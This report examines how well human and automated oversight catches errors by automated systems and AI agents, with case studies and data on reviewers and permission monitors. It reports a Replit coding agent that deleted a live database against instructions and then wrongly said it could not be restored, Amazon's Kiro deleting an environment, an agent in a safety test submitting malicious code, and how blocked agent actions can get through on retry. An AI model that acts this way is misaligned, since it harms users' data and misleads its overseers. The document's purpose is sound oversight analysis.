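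Uber built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the pause, the software left the operator to react without telling her it was waiting. By the end of the pause, the braking Uber allowed the software could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had designed the software to slow the car gradually in that situation instead of braking as hard as it could. The car was about 12 feet from the pedestrian when the alarm sounded.

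The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency.

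Uber had removed several other protections. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radars. Volvo's simulations suggest those systems might have prevented the crash or reduced its force.

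Part of the problem, unusually, was that the software had too little authority to brake. Limiting what an automated system can do makes it safer only if whatever takes over is reliable. In Tempe, the backup was a person monitoring the automation, and according to the NTSB, research consistently finds that people are very poor at this task.

Uber later brought back the second operator, added cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds, kept Volvo's automatic braking on, and let its own software brake hard even when that would only make a crash less severe. The NTSB considered these changes improvements, though only the first two depend on a person paying attention.

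### Insurance denials at Cigna

Cigna, a large US health insurer, uses software called PxDx to compare the procedure on a medical bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The doctor's review is an approval gate, because the software can't refuse payment without it.

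According to internal documents obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 10,000 hours if each claim had taken two minutes. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records. One former doctor described it as "click and submit", with 50 claims taking ten seconds.

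Cigna called the reporting inaccurate. In its public reply, the company says that PxDx is simple code matching, covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and leads to automatic payment of 94% of the claims it checks. It says that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims and come after treatment, so nobody loses care. It also says that most patients don't have to pay the bill themselves, and that clinics can appeal or resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* adds that, by the company's account, a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

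Much of Cigna's reply is compatible with ProPublica's account. A doctor can receive claims in batches of 50 and still approve each batch in seconds. The 94% figure covers claims that never reached a doctor, so it doesn't show how carefully doctors considered the rest. Cigna also gives no figure for the time they spend. The reply does show that the harm is limited, since a wrongly refused vitamin D test is much less serious than a refused operation.

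Neither side has shown how many of the denials were wrong. ProPublica follows one patient, himself a physician, whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Few patients go that far, and one company document predicted that only 5% would appeal. At that rate, patients would not appeal 285,000 of 300,000 denials.

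In 2023, the chair of a congressional committee asked Cigna for its figures. ProPublica reported that she cited a rate of about 80% for overturns on appeal of a different kind of denial, refusals to authorise a procedure in advance. The rate is worrying, but people tend to appeal the decisions that look most clearly wrong, so the error rate among all denials is probably much lower.

The case also bears on Ben Green's argument that a nominal reviewer can help an organisation automate more. Former executives said a full review costs a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without checking them. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and to save about $2.4 million. Those denials were worthwhile because signing them cost so little. Some of them may have been correct, since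 paying every claim unchecked also wastes money.

Patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in 2023. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. Cigna's health plans require a medical director to decide what is medically necessary, and the company argued that its doctors' control over PxDx meets this requirement. The judge found that reading unreasonable if the software makes the decision and a director merely "pushes the button", as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. He dismissed the claims for wrongful denial of benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, Courthouse News reported.

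At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that both sides were still gathering evidence when they signed it in August 2026. No court has yet decided what the doctors did.

### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers' use of chatbots is a clearer test of whether people check a chatbot's output, because the check is easy. A brief cites earlier court decisions, and anyone with access to a legal database can find out within minutes whether a decision exists. The chatbot cannot file the brief, so a person must, and that person has more than 1.2 seconds to check it first.

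People still file court documents containing material that AI invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known example, two New York lawyers submitted a brief in 2023 that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers produced copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. They and their firm had to pay $5,000.

Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a more recent trademark case in which 14 of the 60 decisions cited in one brief didn't exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After he filed more invented citations, the judge ruled against his client by default and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs. The judge objected to his refusal to verify the results, not to the use of AI for legal research.

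Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of such cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 by late November 2026. His quarterly count has fallen this year, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He mostly credits better AI tools for the decline. The latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions.

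Most cases on the list involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers, as *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes. Of the 1,492 American cases in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. Someone without legal training or access to a good database may not know that chatbots invent citations, or how to check them.

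The list also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many people used AI and filed correct documents. Charlotin says *AI Hallucination Cases* covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, with a few exceptions, and doesn't track the use of AI in general. The four quarterly counts for 2026 add up to 1,390. If people filed a million AI-assisted documents over that period, about one in 700 led to an entry, compared with about one in 70 if they filed 100,000.

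Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings, so even a carefully calibrated estimate deserves some caution. If AI use is widespread, the known failures would be a small share of AI-assisted filings, which fits Charlotin's view that there aren't that many.

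UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which legal search tools that consult real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17–33%. Few filings cause trouble, so people are probably removing many of these errors. The small number of problem filings doesn't show that most lawyers check well, though, because judges and opposing lawyers must also overlook some errors, and errors in search results often never reach a draft.

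### Robodebt

Reviewers were present at Uber and Cigna. Australia's Robodebt scheme largely removed them, with much worse results.

The welfare agency had long compared the incomes people reported with tax records. Before Robodebt, officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the discrepancy, obtained pay details from the employer. Under Robodebt, which grew from pilots in 2015 to a national online system in 2016, software raised the debts. By late 2016, the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, the journal of a lawyers' association.

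The software divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Their annual income was $26,000, or $1,000 a fortnight on average. The software would count $1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights they were out of work, and would bill them for benefits they had been entitled to. Information Age reported that about 526,000 people received debt notices.

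The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not follow the law on calculating income. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020, it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

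No one had to approve the calculation, and the software could create a debt from an estimate. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That is right about the old officers, who were useful because they collected evidence the software lacked, namely what the person earned in each fortnight. An officer who approved 500 averaged debts a day without those pay details would have approved the same wrong debts.

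An ordinary officer also could not have fixed the legal problem by approving or rejecting individual files. The method itself had to be rejected, and the people with the authority to do that kept it for almost three years after heavy public criticism began. Robodebt is therefore good evidence against removing the investigation that makes a decision accurate, but weaker evidence for requiring a person to sign off on each decision.

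### Two agents with access to live systems

In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to stop making changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

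The approval gate Lemkin thought he had was only an instruction in the conversation, which the agent could ignore, like the confirmation rule in the simulated shop. He never approved the deletion, because the agent didn't have to stop and ask. The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether people catch errors.

Permissions were the more basic fault, since the agent could write to the live database while it was still building the application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company responded by separating development databases from live ones and working on a planning-only mode for the agent. Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's posts and Replit's replies, but the two agree on the main facts.

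The facts of the second incident are disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that one service in Amazon's AWS was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, in one region in mainland China. It also said that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

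Both explanations can be true, since the agent chose to delete the environment and was able to because it had too much access. Amazon is right that an engineer could have deleted the environment by hand, but the public accounts don't show whether an engineer would have chosen to.

Changes to live systems normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineer's access let the agent get around this requirement. Amazon afterwards required a colleague's review for access to live systems. So although it denied that AI was the cause, part of its remedy was more human review. For Cost Explorer, that may be a sensible precaution even if reviewers catch only some bad changes, since engineers rarely need to delete a whole environment and a short delay does little harm.

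### Breast screening with fewer readings

Sweden's MASAI trial is the best evidence here of human oversight that works in practice, partly because it is a randomised trial rather than an incident. It included more than 105,000 women who attended breast screening in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in much of Europe. In the other group, AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could see the score and, on riskier images, marks on suspicious areas.

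A radiologist still read every image and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, while the AI determined how much human attention each image received. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, also counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings. These are a good measure of what screening missed, although some grow only after the screening.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
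|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Total screen readings | About 61,000 | About 110,000 |

AI-supported screening found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no loss of specificity. There were 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial showed that AI support wasn't more than 20% worse on this measure, as it was designed to, but it didn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers.

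Finding more cancers may not benefit patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The trial hasn't shown a reduction in deaths, which would take much longer to measure. It tested a single AI system with Swedish radiologists, who may be more experienced than those elsewhere.

More generally, the trial supports focusing human review where the risk is highest. The radiologists were also better placed than the refund clerk, because they saw the original images and not just the AI's conclusions. But no group had AI without a radiologist, so the results can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists corrected, or whether they changed some correct assessments into wrong ones.

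### A maintainer who rejected malicious code

In 2026, a human maintainer rejected malicious code from an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing. Maintainers decide which proposed changes enter a software project, so the code needed human approval, and the review stopped a serious error.

Maintainers have some advantages over the doctors at Cigna. They can read the proposed code itself instead of relying on the sender's description, and turning down contributions is a normal part of their work. Permissions also helped, because an agent that has to submit its code to a maintainer can't add it to the project alone.

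One rejection doesn't show how often maintainers catch malicious code, and they have missed some written by people. In 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. The contributor behind it had spent about two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer. An agent might also get malicious code accepted this way, especially if maintainers check its work less closely after months of harmless contributions.

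### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Uber relied on a person to take over within seconds. Waymo runs robotaxis in several US cities with no one in the driver's seat. Remote staff can help when a car requests guidance in a confusing situation, such as an unusual road closure, but the software keeps driving. Nobody watches each car continuously or approves its braking and steering.

A peer-reviewed study led by Waymo staff compared 56.7 million miles of this driving, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused suspected serious injuries or worse. The confidence interval for serious injuries ran from 39% to 99% fewer, so the size of that reduction is much less certain than the fact that there was one. Waymo has since reported similar results over 127 million miles, up to September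 2025.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Waymo has an interest in the result, although US regulators require it to report crashes, which makes them hard to hide. The researchers had to adjust the human figures for crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Deaths are also too rare for a firm conclusion, since Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death. Even so, the choice of benchmark alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

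A low average can still hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been passing stopped school buses, which is illegal and dangerous. Outsiders, including a school district in Texas, had noticed the problem. People still helped find errors, but they did so by examining many trips afterward, and Waymo could then correct every car at once.

Waymo tested for years with people behind the wheel before it removed them, so its record doesn't support skipping that stage. The record does refute the general claim that a high-stakes automated system is safe only if a person supervises it constantly. Most agents are far from having such a record, because few companies have millions of comparable cases, a reliable count of failures and a human benchmark for the same task.

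### What incidents can establish

A single incident can disprove a universal claim, as the Tempe crash disproved the claim that a trained person in the driver's seat is always a sufficient backup. A good investigation can also show how the failure happened, as the NTSB's did by matching the car's data with a video of the operator's face. With less evidence, such as anonymous sources and a company's denial, people may agree that something went wrong but disagree about the cause.

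Incidents are a poor guide to frequency, because the public sees only some of the failures and almost none of the successes. Let *n* be the number of actions and *p* the share of missed errors that become public, with *e* (error rate) and *d* (detection rate) as before. If each error that becomes public counts as one incident, the expected number of public incidents is

$$N = n \times e \times (1-d) \times p$$

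Two hypothetical companies illustrate the problem:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful actions proposed (0.1%) | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 99% | 0% |
| Share of misses that become public | 100% | 10% |
| Public incidents | 10 | 10 |

The number of public incidents is not a reliable measure of how well human review works. Two companies could each have ten incidents even if one has an excellent reviewer and the other a useless one. Incidents might also rise because reviewers are getting worse, companies are using more agents, or journalists are paying more attention.

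Dramatic events also get more publicity. A deleted database is likely to attract press coverage, but a clerk who blocks a wrong refund seldom tells anyone outside the shop, and small errors that nobody notices go unreported. Incidents where a person was nearby may be over-represented, since reporters and courts look for someone who should have stopped the harm.

Investigators also usually can't tell from an incident what would have happened under another arrangement. The NTSB could estimate how an attentive driver would have reacted because it knew the car's speed, the lighting and the line of sight. But it couldn't say how many operators would have been attentive after months of uneventful driving. Uber would have had to watch its own recordings and count the attentive operators to learn that.

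MASAI and Waymo's crash data give better evidence about rates because they include the cases where nothing went wrong. Only MASAI randomly assigned people to the alternatives, and neither measured a reviewer's detection rate. Companies that use approval gates could collect much of the missing information by logging how many actions reviewers saw, which ones they refused, and what a later audit found among those they approved.

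## How oversight can be made more effective, and at what cost

After its coding agent deleted a live database, Replit separated development databases from live ones. The separation protects the data even if nobody is paying attention. Permissions, spending limits and delays share this advantage, so it makes sense for an organisation to set them first and then decide what its reviewers should look at.

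### Limits that work without attention

Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that can already read the latest software documentation and so may not need a general web search tool. Removing the tool takes little away from the assistant and gives attackers one fewer way to reach it. IMDA also recommends that people shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves.

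A spending limit caps the damage even from errors nobody foresaw. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent can use and the most it can transfer (total base salary plus a margin). Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The hardware also hides salaries and bank details from the agent, which uses reference codes instead. The case study gives no figures for errors or blocked payments.

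Suppose the payroll is $500,000 and the margin is 5%. The agent can't overspend by more than $25,000, but it could still pay the right total to the wrong people, so the system also has to check each recipient. A tight ceiling will also block a legitimate payroll in a month with large bonuses. Someone then has to raise it, which brings back the problem of careless approval if a director does so every month without looking.

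An organisation can also delay actions that it can't undo. The refund agent could file returns immediately but hold all payments until the evening. If a monitor noticed at noon that refunds had tripled, the shop could cancel them before any money moved. The drawback is that customers would wait a few hours longer. The shop has to catch the problem before it pays because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns, rolling back an agent's irreversible actions may be impossible.

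Staging can also apply to a whole deployment. GovTech first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for use on non-critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It tested further controls during this phase, then began extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow. Staging a deployment this way delays the benefits for everyone outside the first group.

IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when no approver is reachable, or when the agent tries something that no approval policy covers. If requests were approved automatically after a time limit instead, an action could go ahead just because the approver was away. But refusal can hold up a lot of work, which gives staff a reason to loosen the rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests having software track which steps depend on the blocked action, so that the agent can continue with the others.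 While a refund waits for approval, the agent could still update the customer's address, but it couldn't send an email confirming the refund. Refusal is a bad default where inaction is dangerous, such as for an agent that shuts down overheating machines.

### Why limits are firmer than instructions

A developer who wants to prevent refunds above $500 can write that rule in the agent's instructions or have the payment software reject larger refunds. The model usually follows a written instruction, but it processes the instruction along with the rest of the conversation, so a long conversation or a malicious message can lead it to break the rule. The payment software compares the refund with the limit, and nothing the customer writes affects that comparison. IMDA adds that users tend to write such instructions inconsistently, while an organisation can apply a system-level limit to everyone.

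Users often complain that agents ignore instructions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. It found 6,623 such failures, and in 13% of them the agent had ignored an explicit instruction. The only more common complaint, at 15%, was that the agent kept running without making progress. People mostly post about experiences that annoyed or surprised them, so these percentages don't measure how often agents fail.

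Yet users often respond to a failure by changing the agent's instructions. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, and this was the most common long-term remedy among those who had experienced a given failure, at 36% of the remedies they described. It is a weak remedy for severe failures, but an understandable one, since rewriting a prompt takes a minute and changing permissions may require an administrator.

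Limits also have weaknesses. Someone has to state the rule precisely, and software can check the size of a refund much more easily than the honesty of a complaint. IMDA accepts that a model may be the best safeguard when fixed rules can't define the risk, as with harmful content. A limit also applies only to the tool it is set on, so an agent that loses its payment tool but keeps a web browser may still be able to pay through a website.

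Limits on single tools don't prevent harmful combinations, such as reading a customer list and then attaching it to a routine email. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes rules that forbid certain combinations. For example, an agent that has opened customer records might lose the ability to email outsiders for the rest of the session. This would block some legitimate work, because answering a customer often requires opening their record and then emailing them.

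Limits on agents also need maintenance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools so they can't do damage, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

### Fewer approvals

With limits in place, an organisation can ask for approval less often. Arora and colleagues sort an agent's actions into three tiers, much as Dayos sorted its tickets. The agent can take some actions alone, can only propose others, and must never take the rest. In their example, a hospital agent that coordinates discharges can read a patient's chart and compare medication lists. It can draft discharge instructions for a clinician but can't sign the discharge order. They also want rules for when the agent must give up, such as when it can't resolve missing chart data within two hours. They consulted two senior practitioners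 while developing the scheme and haven't yet tested it.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, is a working example in IMDA's framework. By default, the permissions are:

| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Reading files | None |
| Editing files | Required, and valid for that session |
| Running a system command | Required, and permanent for that project or command |
| Requesting something from the internet | Required |
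| Using an outside tool | Depends on rules that allow, ask or deny, with an extra trust check for a new connection |

Users and organisations can relax these settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems. CodeBuddy also requests approval again if a command looks suspicious, even when the user has approved that kind of command before. For example, if a user has approved a command that fetches a page of documentation, a later version that also writes an unexpected file can trigger a new request.

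Lasting approvals reduce the number of prompts but make each decision more consequential. A user who allows file edits in the morning also allows edits that afternoon, when the agent may be working on something else. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, which should help users who can't read them, though an explanation may repeat the agent's mistake. Tencent gives no figures for how many harmful actions users stop under these settings.

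A person can also review the agent's plan before any work starts. IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit the plan, which is often more useful than accepting or rejecting it. People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but Hyrax, citing Anthropic's data, reports that they reject 39% of plans. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through the prompts.

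That is plausible, but the two rates don't prove it. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. A user may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

Approving a plan helps only if the agent follows it. In 11.5% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit, the agent departed from the expected course of the work, sometimes after the user had approved a plan. A large change of plan should therefore trigger another review, which brings back some of the interruptions that plan review was meant to avoid.

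### What people notice when they supervise agents

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants supervised or checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. It shows its plan, steps and screenshots of its work, and asks for approval before irreversible actions.

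In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan or take over the browser. Even so, many of the results were wrong:

| Task | Completed attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to an online order | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. In the pizza failure, the order included garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, although the basket contained only two.

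These participants had most of the controls that developers offer, so a lack of controls doesn't explain the errors. They found the record of the agent's steps long and repetitive, and several read it only when the final answer seemed odd. They also wanted to see what had changed whenever the agent revised its plan, which would make reviewing the plan a second time much quicker.

The second study compared three types of summary of an agent's finished work. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each type was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

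In the third study, 12 new participants used both the original display and an interface built around the checklist. They judged four answers with each, two right and two wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
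| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the accuracies and average ratings that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. The detection rate was 54% with either display. The new interface apparently made people faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors. With so few participants, even the time saving is uncertain, because its confidence interval includes the possibility of no difference.

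The checklist may have raised confidence because it repeated the agent's claims. If the agent's record wrongly listed a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which few people would do in everyday use. This may have hidden a difference between the displays.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem among 36 participants. They ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but never ran the check that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. An organisation therefore can't assume that reviewers will find defects just because they run many checks or feel confident.

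Longer tasks may be even harder to check. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 12 of them from one company, gave their agents relatively small tasks, which made the work easier to check afterwards.

In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, each participant read descriptions of five of 23 types of failure and rated how serious and how noticeable each would be. Participants tended to expect the more severe types, such as an agent bypassing a security control, to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types). If these expectations are right, a reviewer's average detection rate overstates the protection against the worst errors.

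However, the researchers didn't observe anyone supervising an agent, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type. Some may have rated a failure as severe because it would be hidden.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the agent

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that an overseer needs an independent basis for judgement and must be able to stop the action before it has consequences. In the tablet case, the approval screen could take the original payment method directly from the order database. This would take some one-time programming work and add only seconds to each review. The change wouldn't help with errors that depend on facts outside the database, such as whether the customer has sent back the tablet.

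Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. The clerk would look up the order and choose the payment method independently, unlike most of the nurses, whose checks were primed. But the clerk would then do much of the work the agent was supposed to save, so the method is better suited to a few actions with severe consequences than to every refund.

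A cheaper option is to ask reviewers a question when they approve an action, such as what assumption their approval depends on. IMDA similarly suggests requiring a written justification for high-risk actions. Either could make people think, but tired reviewers can also type a stock answer like "looks fine" every time. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so a company may face pressure to remove such questions.

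They also recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together. A reviewer can then see how the actions relate and answers one request instead of 20. This works well for code that hasn't gone live, but not if one of the 20 actions was a payment, because the money would be sent before the review.

### Measuring the reviewers

IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take to respond. It says a low override rate may signal rubber-stamping, but it may also mean that the agent is good. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 cases and never reject a correct action:

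| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors | 10 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 9% |
| Overrides | 9 | 9 |
| Errors left | 1 | 91 |

Both have an override rate of 0.9%, because an override rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the reviewer's detection rate. Response times are ambiguous too, since a fast reviewer may be careless or experienced. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers take longer on complex cases and whether they ask for more information when the stakes are higher. A reviewer who spends four seconds on every request probably isn't reading the complex ones.

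An organisation can measure the detection rate more directly by planting errors among the agent's proposals, as in the study of teaching-video scores. If the reviewer catches 30% of the planted errors and correctly rejects 9 of every 1,000 actions the agent itself proposed, the agent's error rate is probably about 9 / 0.3, or 30 per 1,000, and about 21 of those errors get through. This estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones.

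Reviewing 100 planted errors at three minutes each would take five hours, and someone would also have to write realistic ones. The software also has to stop a planted action from taking effect if the reviewer approves it. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a different task or retraining. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common, as frequent targets did in visual search, but they could increase false alarms.

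Random audits can find errors of kinds that nobody thought to plant. A second person checks a random sample of approved actions against the original records. This takes longer than the first review, and the auditor will miss some errors too. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. Such a reviewer could be careless, but could also be the only one checking carefully.

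Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data for performance evaluations. Reviewers would then have a reason to improve their figures without reviewing more carefully. A clerk judged on override rates could reject a few correct refunds, and one judged on response times could leave each request open for a minute before approving it. Planted errors are harder to game unless reviewers learn to recognise them.

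Mitchell and colleagues also recommend changes to reviewers' working conditions: enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and rewards for careful review instead of high output. They also want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit when the agent's work is approved. These ideas come from research on automation, psychology and interface design, but the paper doesn't test whether they improve agent oversight. Most of them also require paying for more staff time.

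### Automated review of actions

Software can also take over some approvals. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a setting that lets Claude make permission decisions for the user, with safeguards that check actions before they run. Anthropic has since made this setting the default on several plans. Many experienced users had already switched to approving everything automatically.

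According to gu-log (2026), a blog that reported Anthropic's test results, the error rates were:

| Test | First stage only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by mistake, in 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed, in 52 real cases of an agent going too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed, in 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. Over 10,000 ordinary actions, it reduces the number wrongly blocked from about 850 to 40. That is a reasonable trade for routine programming, but an organisation whose agent can reach customer data might prefer the stricter first stage. The 17% figure comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

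Anthropic also compared the system with people by inserting a dangerous command, disguised as a routine request, into testers' coding sessions. Hyrax reports that 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) caught it, while the automated system blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan's simulation of fatigue lacked this kind of measurement.

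The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it may not hold in other settings. The testers were paid participants, who may take less care than developers protecting their own systems. Anthropic also designed the test, built the software that performed best in it, and has a commercial interest in the result. The result is weak evidence about how well a clerk would check refunds, because the clerk would look for a different kind of error. But it is strong evidence against relying on a coding agent's permission prompts as the main safeguard.

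If every command needed approval from both the software and a person, and each independently missed dangerous commands at the rate found in this test, 9.5% of dangerous commands would get through. The software alone would let through 11%, so the person would add little. If the person could instead overrule any block, and approved dangerous commands as often as the testers did, about 88% would get through. People would probably look more carefully at a command the software had flagged, but the calculation shows why a block shouldn't automatically become a request for human approval.

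Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, avoids involving the user in most cases. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a small model that checks an action before it runs and can open files to see what a command would do. If the model blocks the action, it sends its reasons to the agent, which can often find a safer method without the user's help. Many actions skip this check because they run in a sandbox or are on a list of allowed commands.

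The model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations. Cursor tested the model on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' work, along with invented dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it missed or how many safe ones it blocked. Without those rates, we can't tell from the 4% how well the model reviews actions, just as we can't tell from an override rate how well a person does.

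Cursor's developers also looked for cases where the model gave different answers to the same question, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times. They tightened the model's instructions to make such cases less common. Any that remain are a concern because an agent that retries a blocked action may eventually be allowed to take it. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of being blocked, the chance that three attempts would all be blocked is only 6.4%.

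All of these figures come from companies reporting on their own products. Anthropic says its automatic mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, but Anthropic chose the measures. A convincing independent test would use dangerous actions that the developers hadn't seen, include attackers who adapt to the software, and report misses and false blocks together. It would also cover payments and customer records, because results from programming may not apply to them.

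### An illustrative attention budget

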